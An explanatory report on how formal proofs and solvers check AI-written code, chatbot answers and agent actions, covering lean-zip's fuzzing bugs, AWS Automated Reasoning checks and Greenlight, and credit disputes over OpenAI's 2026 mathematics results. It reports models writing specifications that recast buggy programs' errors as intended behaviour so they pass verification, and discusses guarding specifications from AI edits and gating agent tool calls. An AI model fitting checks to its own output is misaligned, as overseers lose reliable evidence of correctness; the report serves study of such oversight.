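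Their score averages two rates, the share of faithful pairs that the tool accepts and the share of faulty pairs that it rejects. Claimcheck scored 88% to 93%, depending on the language, compared with 80% to 84% for a single model that saw both texts. Some of the improvement came from better instructions, since the single model reached 83% to 89% when given a list of harmless ways to rewrite a specification. Most of claimcheck's remaining advantage came from wrongly rejecting fewer faithful specifications. In Lean, it caught only 88% of the faulty ones, while the single model with the list caught 96%, so claimcheck could be the worse choice for a formal gate.

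A better model may matter as much as a better procedure. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91% to 95% in a single reading, and a version of the two-step method added at most four points. Reading a specification can also miss faults that running it would reveal. Amster and colleagues cite another benchmark, Verus-SpecGym, in which a model missed a quarter of the faults that an executable test exposed.

Two models can also formalize the same text separately. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tried this with the numerical eligibility rules in 96 clinical trial documents. One model wrote a formal condition for who may take part, another wrote a program to decide the same question, and Dafny checked whether the condition and the program always gave the same answer. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, they agreed on 59% of the documents that Maji could evaluate. A newer pair of models agreed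 on 34%. The instructions probably caused some of the disagreement, because one model was told to read the text literally and the other to infer the clinical intent.

Agreement between two models can also be misleading. When both models received the same list of facts extracted in advance, 50 of 52 documents passed on the first attempt, but the models had no chance to read the text differently. In another case, the second model's program passed because it called the first model's condition.

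Writing the specification after the program is also risky. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues gave three models programming problems with incorrect human solutions in C, without saying that the solutions were wrong. The models had to specify what each program should do, so a faithful specification would make the verifier reject the program. About a quarter of the 903 incorrect programs received a specification that was clearly faithful and led to a rejection. Between 4% and 9% of the programs, depending on the model, passed verification. In most of those cases, the specification described the program's mistake as the intended behaviour, rather than just being too loose to rule it out.

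Hiding the code from the model prevents it from fitting the specification to the code, but makes verification harder because proof hints such as loop invariants depend on the code. For correct programs, models that saw only the request and the function's signature wrote specifications that verified 9% of the time, compared with 23% for models that saw only the code. Wang and colleagues also had models derive the preconditions and postconditions from the request before looking at the code. For incorrect programs, this raised the number of faithful specifications across all three models only from 676 to 680.

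### A compression library with a proof

A larger test of what program proofs cover came from zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), de Moura describes how Kim Morrison had Claude convert zlib to Lean with little human guidance, producing lean-zip. Claude first wrote a readable Lean version of the zlib format, including DEFLATE, its core compression method. After this version passed the original library's tests, Claude stated and proved theorems about it. A faster version, with a proof that it is equivalent to the first, was still in progress in February 2026.

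Its main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing the result gives back exactly the original data. The size limit comes from how Claude built the proof, which needed a bound on the number of steps. In a later version, shown in slides on the Lean website, the user chooses a maximum output size and the theorem covers all data up to that size.

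The theorem establishes that compressing a file with lean-zip and then decompressing it recovers the original data, which no amount of testing could establish for every possible file. But it does not fully specify a compression library, because a program that copies data unchanged would also satisfy it. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, so it doesn't establish what happens with a damaged file or one designed by an attacker. Other evidence covers some of what the theorem leaves out. For example, the original library's tests give some assurance that lean-zip handles the zlib format correctly.

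### What 105 million test runs found

In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan fuzzed lean-zip, running it on huge numbers of random or altered inputs to see whether it failed. He describes the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*.

Gopinathan gave the job to a Claude agent. He first removed the theorems and documentation, because an agent that knew the code was supposed to be correct might give up early. He also removed the parts that called the original C library. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, used tools that detect memory errors, and wrote 48 malicious files based on known types of zlib vulnerability. In more than 105 million runs, it found four inputs that crashed the program. Gopinathan reports two underlying bugs.

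One was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, which no theorem covered. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed data, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the figure against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file could list a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) and crash the program. An attacker could use such a file to make a service unavailable, which is called denial of service. The ordinary `unzip` program handles the same file safely.

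The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that compiled Lean programs use. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, and it computes this sum in 64 bits. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and a longer file overwrites whatever comes next in memory. Attackers can sometimes use such an overflow to take control of a program. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 available at the time, and a five-line program could trigger it.

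The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own Lean code, and neither bug contradicts a theorem about it.

The title of Gopinathan's post suggests a pessimistic reading. People run a whole program, including its archive reader and runtime, and lean-zip could crash or corrupt memory. Anyone who had heard it was verified would reasonably have expected better. It is easy to call a whole project verified when only some parts are. Gopinathan himself first describes all the code he tested as verified, and only later explains that no theorems covered the archive reader.

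On the other reading, the proofs established everything they were meant to. Gopinathan largely agrees and calls the absence of memory errors in the application code the more remarkable result. He compares it with CompCert, a verified C compiler. A 2011 study that tested compilers with random programs found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimization passes.

The second reading is right about the theorems, but the fuzzing is weaker evidence for them than it seems. The reported results are about crashes and memory errors, and Lean's design prevents most memory errors even in programs without correctness proofs. The results are therefore little evidence of whether lean-zip would have returned wrong data without its proofs. The round-trip theorem is still the best evidence that it returns the right data.

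### What a program proof assumes

The runtime is one of several things that must work for a verified program to behave as its proof predicts.

| Part | Assumption |
| --- | --- |
| Solver | When it reports that no counterexample exists, none does |
| Verifier | Its formulas describe the program correctly |
| Compiler | The executable behaves as the source code does |
| Runtime | Memory management and other supporting code work |
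| External functions | Code in other languages behaves as its description promises |
| Hardware | The processor and memory work as specified |
| Environment | Callers satisfy the preconditions, and files, networks and clocks behave as expected |

For a program proved in Lean, the kernel takes the place of the solver, with its own risk of soundness bugs.

TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a failure of the first assumption. TBTL develops a verifier for zero-knowledge programs, which prove facts about secret data without revealing it. The verifier relies on cvc5, an SMT solver. Given the equation 2x + y = 4, cvc5 reported that there was no solution, although x = 2 and y = 0 is one. The solver had treated x and y as bits, each 0 or 1, which would make the left side at most 3. A false report of "no solution" can make a faulty program appear safe. TBTL found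 the bug while testing its verifier. Its fix moved six lines of code and became part of cvc5 in February 2026.

Dafny has had bugs in its verifier and its compilers. Irfan and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Dafny*, generated random programs for which they already knew the correct verification result. They also compiled programs into several languages and compared the outputs. They found 31 bugs, all of which Dafny's developers confirmed. One remedy is to prove the tools correct, as *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025) does for a compiler and a verification-condition generator that handle part of the language.

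Developers can also avoid a compiler they don't want to trust, but they then have to trust whatever replaces it. Amazon uses SampCert, a verified Lean library, to protect private data by adding random noise. According to slides on the Lean website, a separate program translates the library's code for deployment instead of Lean's compiler.

Problems also arise when verified code interacts with unverified code. Suppose a Python program calls the compiled version of `Sum` from the previous section with n = −1. The loop never runs and the method returns 0, although (−1)² is 1. The proof is still valid because it assumes that n is at least 0. Dafny checks that callers written in Dafny meet this precondition, but it can't check the Python caller. A Dafny option can add a runtime check, which Silva and colleagues use to reject invalid test inputs.

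Dafny accepts a programmer's description of an external function without checking it. If the programmer writes that the function returns a whole number strictly between 3 and 4, Dafny can prove anything about the code after the call, because no such number exists.

Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found 16 bugs in three verified systems, mostly where verified and unverified parts met. Some came from the specifications. One of the systems, IronFleet, was written in Dafny and keeps copies of data consistent across several computers. If a client repeats a request because the first reply got lost, IronFleet carries it out only once. As Silva and colleagues recount, IronFleet's specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection with a small patch, and the system still passed verification.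 A later tool, IronSpec, found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems.

Even a proof that covers machine code depends on a description of the processor. CompCert's description of PowerPC chips did not limit the size of a number stored inside an instruction, although a real instruction has a fixed number of bits for it.

Processors can also leak information through timing, which a specification of inputs and outputs normally doesn't cover. De Moura gives the example of an AI-written encryption library that passes every test but whose running time varies slightly with the secret key. A proof could rule this out only if the specification requires constant running time.

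### Qualifying the verifier instead of the generator

De Moura suggests that verified code generation could cut certification time for aerospace, automotive and medical products from years to weeks. Aviation's rules offer some support for this, because they allow the use of an AI generator that nobody has shown to be reliable.

DO-178C is the main standard for software on aircraft, and DO-330 is its companion for software tools. A developer must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody checks the tool's output in the way the standard prescribes. Qualifying a tool means producing evidence that a particular version works for its intended use.

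The evidence a developer needs depends on the harm the tool could do. A code generator can put an error into the aircraft's software, while a verifier can only miss one. For the most critical software, a generator whose output goes unchecked needs the highest of five qualification levels. A verifier needs the lowest, or the second lowest if its results also justify skipping other checks. To reach the highest level, a developer must write detailed requirements for the tool and test it thoroughly against them, and nobody has shown how to do this for a large language model.

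The case for leaving the AI generator unqualified has four premises:

1. A tool needs qualification only if its output escapes the prescribed checks.
2. A verifier checks the AI-written program against a specification that the AI cannot change.
3. The developer has qualified the verifier for this purpose.
4. Other checks cover everything else that the standard requires of the program.

If all four hold, the generator needs no qualification.

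The first premise comes from the standard, which requires an AI's code to pass the prescribed checks, much as a human programmer's code must.

The second depends on the protections described in the previous section, such as rejecting new assumptions and preventing the AI from changing the specification.

The third premise is harder to satisfy. For Dafny, the developer would need evidence about both the translation into formulas and the solver, and would have to reassess them after an update. The slides on the Lean website call Dafny's trusted base "vast". A small proof checker would be easier to qualify, and the same argument could then apply to the solver, Z3, which would need no qualification if a qualified checker rechecked every certificate it produced. De Moura adds that the verifier should not come from the company that supplies the AI, which would have a conflict of interest.

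The fourth premise requires the most work. Beyond correct behaviour, the standard requires evidence that the program fits the available time and memory, follows the coding rules, and contains only code that serves a requirement. AxDafny's correct but slow programs would fail the requirement on time and memory. Verified generation could save much of the time spent writing and checking code, but certification could be finished in weeks only if the rest of the work also became much faster.

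Part of that work is validating the requirements, or checking that they describe what the system needs to do. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) reports a test on 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which filters the blood of people with kidney failure. An AI system called VERIMED translated them into formulas, back into English and into formulas again. The two sets of formulas were logically equivalent for all 64 requirements. But the solver revealed hidden defects in the original requirements, and a faithful translation would preserve those defects. A solver might detect that two alarm rules conflict, but deciding at what blood pressure an alarm should sound takes medical knowledge.

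The developer also has to test the finished program. A 156-byte test file exposed the bug in Lean's runtime, which no theorem about lean-zip's source code could have revealed. DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, allows proofs to replace some reviews and tests, but it still requires tests of the executable on the hardware it will run on.

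## Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock

A chatbot that wrongly promises a refund or a period of leave can lose a company money and trust. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells Automated Reasoning checks to catch such answers. The checks have been generally available since August 2025 as part of Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models. Like Dafny and Verus, they rely on an SMT solver. But chatbot answers and company rules are in ordinary English, so language models have to translate both into logic before the solver can compare them.

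### From a handbook to logical rules

The customer uploads a document, such as an employee handbook, and a language model extracts a policy, which consists mainly of variables and rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives a parental-leave example with the variables `isFullTime`, `tenureMonths` and `eligibleForParentalLeave`. The first rule below comes from AWS, and the second is added here for a handbook that excludes everyone who doesn't meet the first rule's conditions.

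```lisp
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12))
    eligibleForParentalLeave)

(=> (not (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)))
    (not eligibleForParentalLeave))
```

Both rules are in SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers, which puts each operator before what it applies to. The sign `=>` means "if … then". The first rule makes full-time employees with more than 12 months of service eligible, and the second makes all other employees ineligible.

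The second rule is easy to miss because English often leaves it unstated. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives the example "Employees with 1+ year of service get parental leave". AWS expects this policy to rule out someone with three months of service, and most readers would agree. But a word-for-word translation produces only a rule like the first one, which doesn't determine whether that person qualifies.

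The model translates long documents one passage at a time, and software then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025), by the Amazon researchers who built the checks, describes how this went wrong with Ryanair's refund policy. The policy first denies refunds to passengers who did not travel although their flight operated, and a later section gives exceptions, such as for passengers denied boarding. The model turned both passages into rules without exceptions, so the rules contradicted each other about passengers denied boarding.

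A person can then review the policy using several aids from AWS. A "fidelity report" links each rule to the statements it came from and scores how well the policy covers the document. Other software checks for contradictions between rules, or uses fixed templates to translate the rules into stiff but reliable English. The customer can also test the policy on sample questions and answers with known results, and AWS can generate these samples.

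Since June 2026, AWS has also had a feature that works out the changes a policy needs to pass its tests, according to *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). The customer has to approve each change. A policy that passes can still be wrong about cases that no test covers, and if a test has the wrong expected result, this process adds the mistake to the policy.

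Reviewing the Ryanair policy took several hours, partly because the original text was ambiguous. Passengers may be able to get a refund if their flight's departure is delayed by at least five hours. The text is unclear about whether those who wait and then fly can claim one, and only the airline can decide that.

### Checking one answer

Suppose a full-time employee with 18 months of service asks about parental leave, and the chatbot replies that they are eligible. Language models translate the question into two premises, `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 18`, and the reply into a claim, `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`. The solver then looks for a case in which the rules and premises hold but the claim is false. There is none, so the finding is VALID.

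If an employee with only three months of service gets the same reply, the claim is false in every case, and the finding is INVALID. If the claim is true in some cases and false in others, the finding is SATISFIABLE. This could happen if the handbook also required a form that neither the question nor the reply mentioned.

The solver must also confirm that the premises are compatible with the rules. If they are not, as when someone claims to be both full-time and part-time, the finding is IMPOSSIBLE. The reply and its opposite would both follow from such premises, just as any conclusion follows from contradictory hypotheses in a theorem.

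In the following table of all seven findings, M stands for the policy's rules, P for the premises and C for the claim.

| Finding | Meaning | What AWS recommends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VALID | M and P together imply C | Serve the answer and log the supporting rules |
| INVALID | M and P together imply that C is false | Rewrite the answer or block it |
| SATISFIABLE | C may be true or false, depending on facts not given | Add the missing conditions, ask the user, or serve the answer with a caveat |
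| IMPOSSIBLE | P contradicts M or itself, or the rules in M conflict | Check the input, then the policy |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The models' translations disagree too much | Ask the user to clarify, or improve the policy's variables |
| TOO_COMPLEX | The input exceeds the system's processing capacity | Shorten the input or simplify the policy |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | Some or all of the text matches nothing in the policy | Add variables if the text is relevant |

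The checks return a finding for each claim in an answer, and the worst finding becomes the overall result. AWS ranks an ambiguous translation as worse than an invalid claim.

The solver is most useful when rules interact. Bayless and colleagues invented a park that charges $50 for admission, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10% tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and the chatbot says they can't. Admission would cost them $35.75 without credit, which the park sells at 60 cents per dollar of admission. Using credit cuts the senior discount to 25%, but buying $15 of credit for $9 still brings the total down to $35.34, so the senior can afford to visit. The solver found this exception, while two Claude models accepted the chatbot's answer.

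Even so, the check returned SATISFIABLE rather than INVALID, because the visitor had not said whether they would buy credit. This finding was lenient, since the visitor had asked whether they could get in at all and the answer was wrong.

### When the translations disagree

The models that translate the question and answer can make mistakes, so the service has several of them translate independently and then uses the solver to check whether the translations are logically equivalent. For example, `(> tenureMonths 12)` and `(>= tenureMonths 13)` count as the same condition if `tenureMonths` is a whole number.

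The confidence score is the share of translations that support a given reading. If it falls below a threshold the customer sets, the service returns TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS and shows how the readings differ. A higher threshold gives fewer definite findings but makes them more reliable. Bayless and colleagues used three translations, so the score could only be one third, two thirds or 1, and thresholds of 0.7 and 0.95 would have had the same effect.

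AWS says the English descriptions of the variables are the most important factor in translation accuracy. If `tenureMonths` is described only as how long someone has worked, a model may not convert "2 years" to 24. A better description gives the unit, explains the conversion, and specifies that the months must be continuous.

Confidence measures agreement, though, and models can agree on a mistake.

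### Wrong answers that pass

Suppose an employee writes that they are full-time, joined 20 months ago, left for a year, and then returned. They have worked for the company for at most eight months, so a chatbot that says they are eligible is wrong. But if every model sets `tenureMonths` to 20, the confidence is 1.0 and the finding is VALID. The solver's result is correct for that input, because a full-time employee with 20 months of service qualifies.

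An error in the rules can have the same result. Suppose the model that converted the handbook into rules wrote `or` instead of `and`, so that anyone who is full-time or has more than 12 months of service is eligible. A part-time employee with three years of service asks about leave, and the chatbot answers that they are eligible. The models translate the question and answer correctly, but the finding is VALID even though the answer is wrong.

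The faulty rule does more damage because it affects every long-serving part-time employee until someone corrects it, but it is easier to catch. One test question about a part-time employee would expose it before the policy went into use, whereas nobody can review in advance how the models will translate every future message.

A relevant phrase may also match no variable. In AWS's example, a student says they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the finding may be VALID. The finding will probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, and AWS recommends treating such text as a warning, but an application that checks only for VALID will miss the warning.

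### A detector that can become a gate

AWS states that the checks work in "detect mode only", which means they report problems but cannot block content as other Bedrock safeguards can. AWS advises against serving an INVALID answer, but the service does not prevent it.

A customer can withhold every answer that the checks don't mark VALID. The application would have to wait for the complete answer, since the checks can't process a partial one, and then for the result. Bayless and colleagues report an average delay of 5 to 15 seconds with three translations.

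Such a gate would hold back many good answers, so AWS suggests sending the findings to the chatbot so it can try again. In a revised version of their paper, An, Bayless and colleagues tested this on policies from six businesses. Three rounds of revision raised the share of VALID answers from 9% to 46%. Most of the improvement came from SATISFIABLE answers, which often need only an added condition, such as "if you have also submitted the form".

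Repeated attempts also give a wrong answer more chances to pass. If a checker approves 2% of wrong answers and a chatbot makes five independent wrong attempts, the chance that at least one passes is nearly 10%. A small test by An and colleagues is reassuring. It included 14 questions that human annotators had judged unanswerable from the documents. After up to ten rounds of revision, Amazon's checks approved an answer to only one of them, while the four rival methods each approved answers to nine to 14.

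### Where the 99% comes from

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" from language models. The launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), uses the phrase "verification accuracy" instead. Neither names a dataset or defines accuracy. A later AWS post, *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, limits the figure to "unambiguous translations" and cites the release announcement, which contains no such limit. In June 2026, AWS still advertised 99% without that limit in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*.

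The closest published match is the soundness figure in the Amazon researchers' paper, 99.2% in the 2025 version and 99.4% in the revision. The paper came out three months after the claim, so the connection is an inference from the similar numbers. The researchers also use "soundness" in an unusual sense. In logic, a sound checker never accepts something that doesn't follow. Here, soundness is a rate:

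soundness = 1 − (wrong answers marked VALID) / (all answers checked)

For the revised test, An and colleagues started from ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents whose answers are often true only under certain conditions. They made wrong or incomplete answers by removing conditions, reversing claims or merging contradictory conditions. The resulting test set had 377 correct answers and 186 that should not pass, including the 14 answers to unanswerable questions. Each answer went through the checks three times, for 1,689 decisions in all. The checks used policies that no person had reviewed.

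The last two rows of the table are not from the paper. They show how two useless checkers would score.

| Method | Correct answers approved, of 1,131 | Other answers approved, of 558 | Soundness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon's checks, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% |
| Amazon's checks, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% |
| Three language-model judges agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% |
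| LINC, another system that translates text into logic | 75 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Approve everything | 1,131 | 558 | 67.0% |
| Approve nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Amazon's checks confirmed 14.9% of the correct answers. Their accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. "Accuracy at detecting correct responses" could reasonably mean either figure, and both are far below 99%.

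The checks made few wrong approvals, a third as many as the panel of language-model judges. Much of this advantage came from requiring the translations to agree. With a single translation, Amazon's system did about as well as the judges, approving slightly fewer wrong answers and slightly fewer correct ones. The 2025 version of the paper called soundness above 99% "unattainable by existing approaches", but the revision includes LINC, which scored higher. However, LINC is hardly a practical alternative, since it gave no verdict in 41% of cases.

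These figures depend on only ten wrong approvals, which could come from as few as four examples because the test ran each example three times. Answers altered by a fixed procedure also may not resemble the mistakes real chatbots make, as An and colleagues acknowledge. Their version of the dataset is not public, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

### One thousand answers

Suppose a chatbot gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. At roughly the rates in the revised test, the checks would mark 15% of the right answers (135) and 2% of the wrong ones (two) as VALID. Soundness would be 99.8%, because only two of the 1,000 answers would be wrongly approved, but 765 right answers would remain unconfirmed.

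If a worse chatbot gets 500 answers right, the same checks approve 75 right answers and ten wrong ones. Soundness is still 99%, but 12% of the approved answers are wrong. The soundness figure barely changes because every answer the checks don't approve counts as a success, including hundreds of correct ones.

An and colleagues say they chose this measure because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day, and want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. They concede that a checker can raise its soundness by abstaining, and also report the share of correct answers that the checker confirms. They argue that an unconfirmed answer is not a failure, because the chatbot can revise it or pass the question to a member of staff.

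This makes sense for a company that mainly worries about harmful approvals and can pay for the extra staff time. But someone who receives an approved answer will want to know how often approved answers are right. In the revised test, 169 of the 179 approvals were correct, so about one in 18 was wrong. If a service checked 5,000 answers a day and wrongly approved the same share of all answers as in the test, it would approve about 30 bad ones a day, or fewer if its chatbot made fewer mistakes than the test set had.

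Human review of the policy probably helps a lot. In the Ryanair study, which used 62 test decisions, it raised the share of correct answers that the checker confirmed from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. The resulting 100% soundness is limited evidence, because only 18 of the answers should have failed. A checker that wrongly approved one such answer in ten would still have a 15% chance of a perfect score. The reviewers had also seen about two thirds of the tests while revising the policy.

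### What the solver proves

A VALID finding means that the solver has proved that the translated claim follows from the translated premises and the policy's rules. AWS's reference page for programmers, *AutomatedReasoningCheckValidFinding*, goes further and says that the claims are "definitively true", with "no possible alternative interpretations". Customers who read this may well conclude that the chatbot's answer is true, but AWS's page on concepts warns that the translation "may contain errors". *VeriCoT* (2025), which describes a similar system for checking a model's reasoning, likewise limits its guarantee to the formal version of the text.

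To conclude that an accepted answer is true, we treat the policy's rules as the axioms and the translated answer as the formal statement. Language models write both. Experts can spend as long as they like examining a theorem's single formal statement, but a chatbot needs a new one for every answer, and normally nobody reads it before the user gets the reply.

The premises may also be false. If an employee says they have worked for 18 months, the checks use that figure without verifying it. And if the policy is based on last year's handbook, answers that match last year's rules will pass.

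A true answer can mislead even when it is translated correctly. In *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue that people routinely infer more from a statement than logic allows. For example, under the leave policy above, "Full-time employees with more than five years of service are eligible" is true and would pass, but an employee with two years of service would probably wrongly conclude that they don't qualify. Chan and colleagues suggest using language models to look for these misleading conclusions, because the models tend to draw the same inferences as people.

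AWS's better argument is that each finding leaves a record. *Prove it part 2* describes every verdict as "backed by a proof you can inspect". A VALID or INVALID finding comes with the translation and the rules that led to it, so an outsider with a theorem prover could derive the result again. If a part-time employee complained about the mistaken approval above, an auditor could find the faulty `or` in the rule, trace it to the sentence in the handbook, and look up other employees it had affected. A language model used as a judge can also explain its verdict, but the explanation may not be the real reason for it.

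The record is most useful once someone suspects a mistake, because the log entry for a mistranslated answer looks much like the entry for a correct one, with the same verdict and perhaps the same confidence of 1.0. To learn how often its approvals are wrong, a company would have to compare a sample of them with the original conversations. Amazon's researchers have published the only detailed measurements discussed here, and outside criticism has been more general. When AWS first previewed the checks, Peter van der Putten, who heads the AI lab at the software company Pegasystems, told ITPro that they would not solve the hallucination problem (*AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations*).

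### Checking what an agent does

An AI agent's actions are easier to check than a chatbot's sentences. An agent uses a tool, such as a payment system, by sending a request with named fields and values, for example a customer number and an amount. Rules can refer to these fields directly, so no language model has to translate anything during the check.

AWS already offers AgentCore Policy, which enforces rules in Cedar, the permissions language whose releases depend on Lean proofs. In December 2026 it previewed another service, Greenlight. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that a language model drafts rules from a company's documents and records, automated reasoning looks for conflicts and unintended access, and people approve the result. Software outside the agent then checks each tool call, rather than the agent's answers,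 and blocks any call that breaks a rule. The agent can't change the rules and can use only the tools that someone has allowed.

The solver can also consider combinations of actions before the rules take effect. An agent may be harmless if it can only read customer records or only send email outside the company, but an agent that can do both could leak the records. The analyst Frank Dickson, quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), considers this search through possible sequences of tool calls one of Greenlight's main additions to earlier products.

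AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, justified the product by saying that an agent with a 0.1% error rate at each step has only about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps correctly (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*). If the errors are independent, the chance is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. But a gate prevents only the errors that break a rule. A gate with a $500 limit on refunds would stop an agent from refunding $5,000, but not from refunding $100 to the wrong customer.

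Dickson also describes what the proofs assume, drawing largely on AWS's own documentation. Greenlight assumes that a tool's reports are correct, so if an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof does not cover that error. A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover other spellings. The permissions analysis covers the gateway the customer specifies and does not confirm that the agent has no access to a different one.

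Writing the rules is still the hardest part. A finance department can set a refund limit, but a solver can't check an instruction as vague as using good judgement with upset customers, an example from another analyst, Shashi Bellamkonda. Many exceptions are known only to long-serving staff. Garman told AWS's partner companies that customers would need their help writing the rules (Millward, 2026, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*). Dickson says mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is right.

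## What a correct proof leaves unsettled: novelty, credit and understanding

When a company announces a proof, it usually claims or implies more than that a theorem is true. It also suggests that the result is new, that credit is given correctly, and that someone understands why the theorem holds. Often the announcement is also meant to show how capable the AI system is. Lean checks none of these claims, so any of them can be false even if the proof is valid and its formal statement is correct.

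A correct proof may not be new. In October 2025, OpenAI claimed that its model had "solved" ten open Erdős problems. Within days, Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of those problems, pointed out that the model had only found published solutions (Mentat, *The redemption proof*, 2026). Lean would accept a correct formal version of any of those solutions, because it has no record of who proved what first.

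### OpenAI's ten results of August 2026

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, a 249-page manuscript with ten new results and a Lean proof of each. An internal version of GPT-6 Astra had found the arguments. OpenAI released the finished model in September, as Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported. The table summarizes the manuscript.

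| Subject | What the model proved |
| --- | --- |
| Sphere packing | A stricter upper limit on how densely equal balls can fill a space of many dimensions |
| Codes | Stricter upper limits on how many messages a code can hold if any two must differ in a given share of their digits |
| Sofic groups | At least one group is not "sofic", meaning that permutations of finite sets can't approximate it |
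| Connes's rigidity conjecture | The conjecture is false, because infinitely many different groups of the relevant kind share an algebra that was supposed to identify the group |
| The permanent | A formula for this relative of the determinant, for an n × n table, must have a length of at least about n⁴/log n |
| Quantum games | If two players who share entangled particles can't be sure of winning a game, their chance of winning many copies at once falls exponentially |
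| Closest vector problem | Finding even roughly the nearest point of a high-dimensional grid is computationally hard |
| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | A convex shape whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it has a volume of at most (n + 1)ⁿ/n!, which is 4.5 in the plane |
| Ramsey numbers | The largest network whose links can be given k colours without a one-coloured triangle grows faster than exponentially in k |
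| Extremal graph theory | Two conjectures about how many links a network can have without containing certain patterns are false |

The exponent in the limit on sphere-packing density had not improved since 1978. The old limit in d dimensions shrank roughly like 2^(−0.5991d), and the new one shrinks like 2^(−0.6044d). In 1,000 dimensions, the new limit is about 40 times lower, ignoring slower-changing factors. The proof also shows that the method behind it, the Cohn–Elkies linear program, can't give a better exponent. Bloom called the ten results "big news", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*, and rated them above the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May.

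OpenAI's announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, puts the token cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. People then used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model wrote the Lean proofs. According to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post by noze, the Lean files have no gaps and use only the three standard axioms. They come with a list of twelve main statements for readers to compare with the manuscripts. On the day of release, the list's review status was "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not begun.

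### Earlier work behind two of the proofs

OpenAI first announced that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Mathematicians soon objected.

Two days after the release, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University posted his own statement, *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (Miller, 2026). He calls the sphere-packing result deeply impressive but objects to a companion document, OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*, which is an AI model's account of how each proof came about. Its second page applies the Mellin transform to the functions used in the sphere-packing method. For functions that depend only on distance from a central point, this turns the Fourier transform, which is hard to control, into a reflection and a multiplication by a known factor. Miller says the document presents this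 step as the first new idea, although he and Henry Cohn had used it prominently in a 2016 paper that OpenAI did not cite.

The sphere-packing chapter of the 1 August manuscript cites standard reference works for the Mellin identity and does not include the 2016 paper in its list of references. But the flyingpenguin blog post *ThanksNOTgiving*, which is hostile to OpenAI, says the manuscript cites the paper once, for a preliminary step, so OpenAI may have added the citation in a later version.

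Miller also makes two stronger charges, for which there is less evidence. In his statement he argues that the model must have got the idea from his paper in training, and he told Scientific American (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*) that the problem seemed "completely systematic" and pointed to research misconduct. The Mellin transform is a standard tool for functions of this kind, so a model could have arrived at it without the paper, though Cohn and Miller would still deserve the citation because they published first. On the second charge, Miller had read barely two pages when he wrote, but he was not the first to complain. In May, Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the mathematicians who checked the unit distance result, had written that the AI's paper did not properly reference closely related ideas (quoted by a reader on Slashdot, *OpenAI Claims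 It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, 2026).

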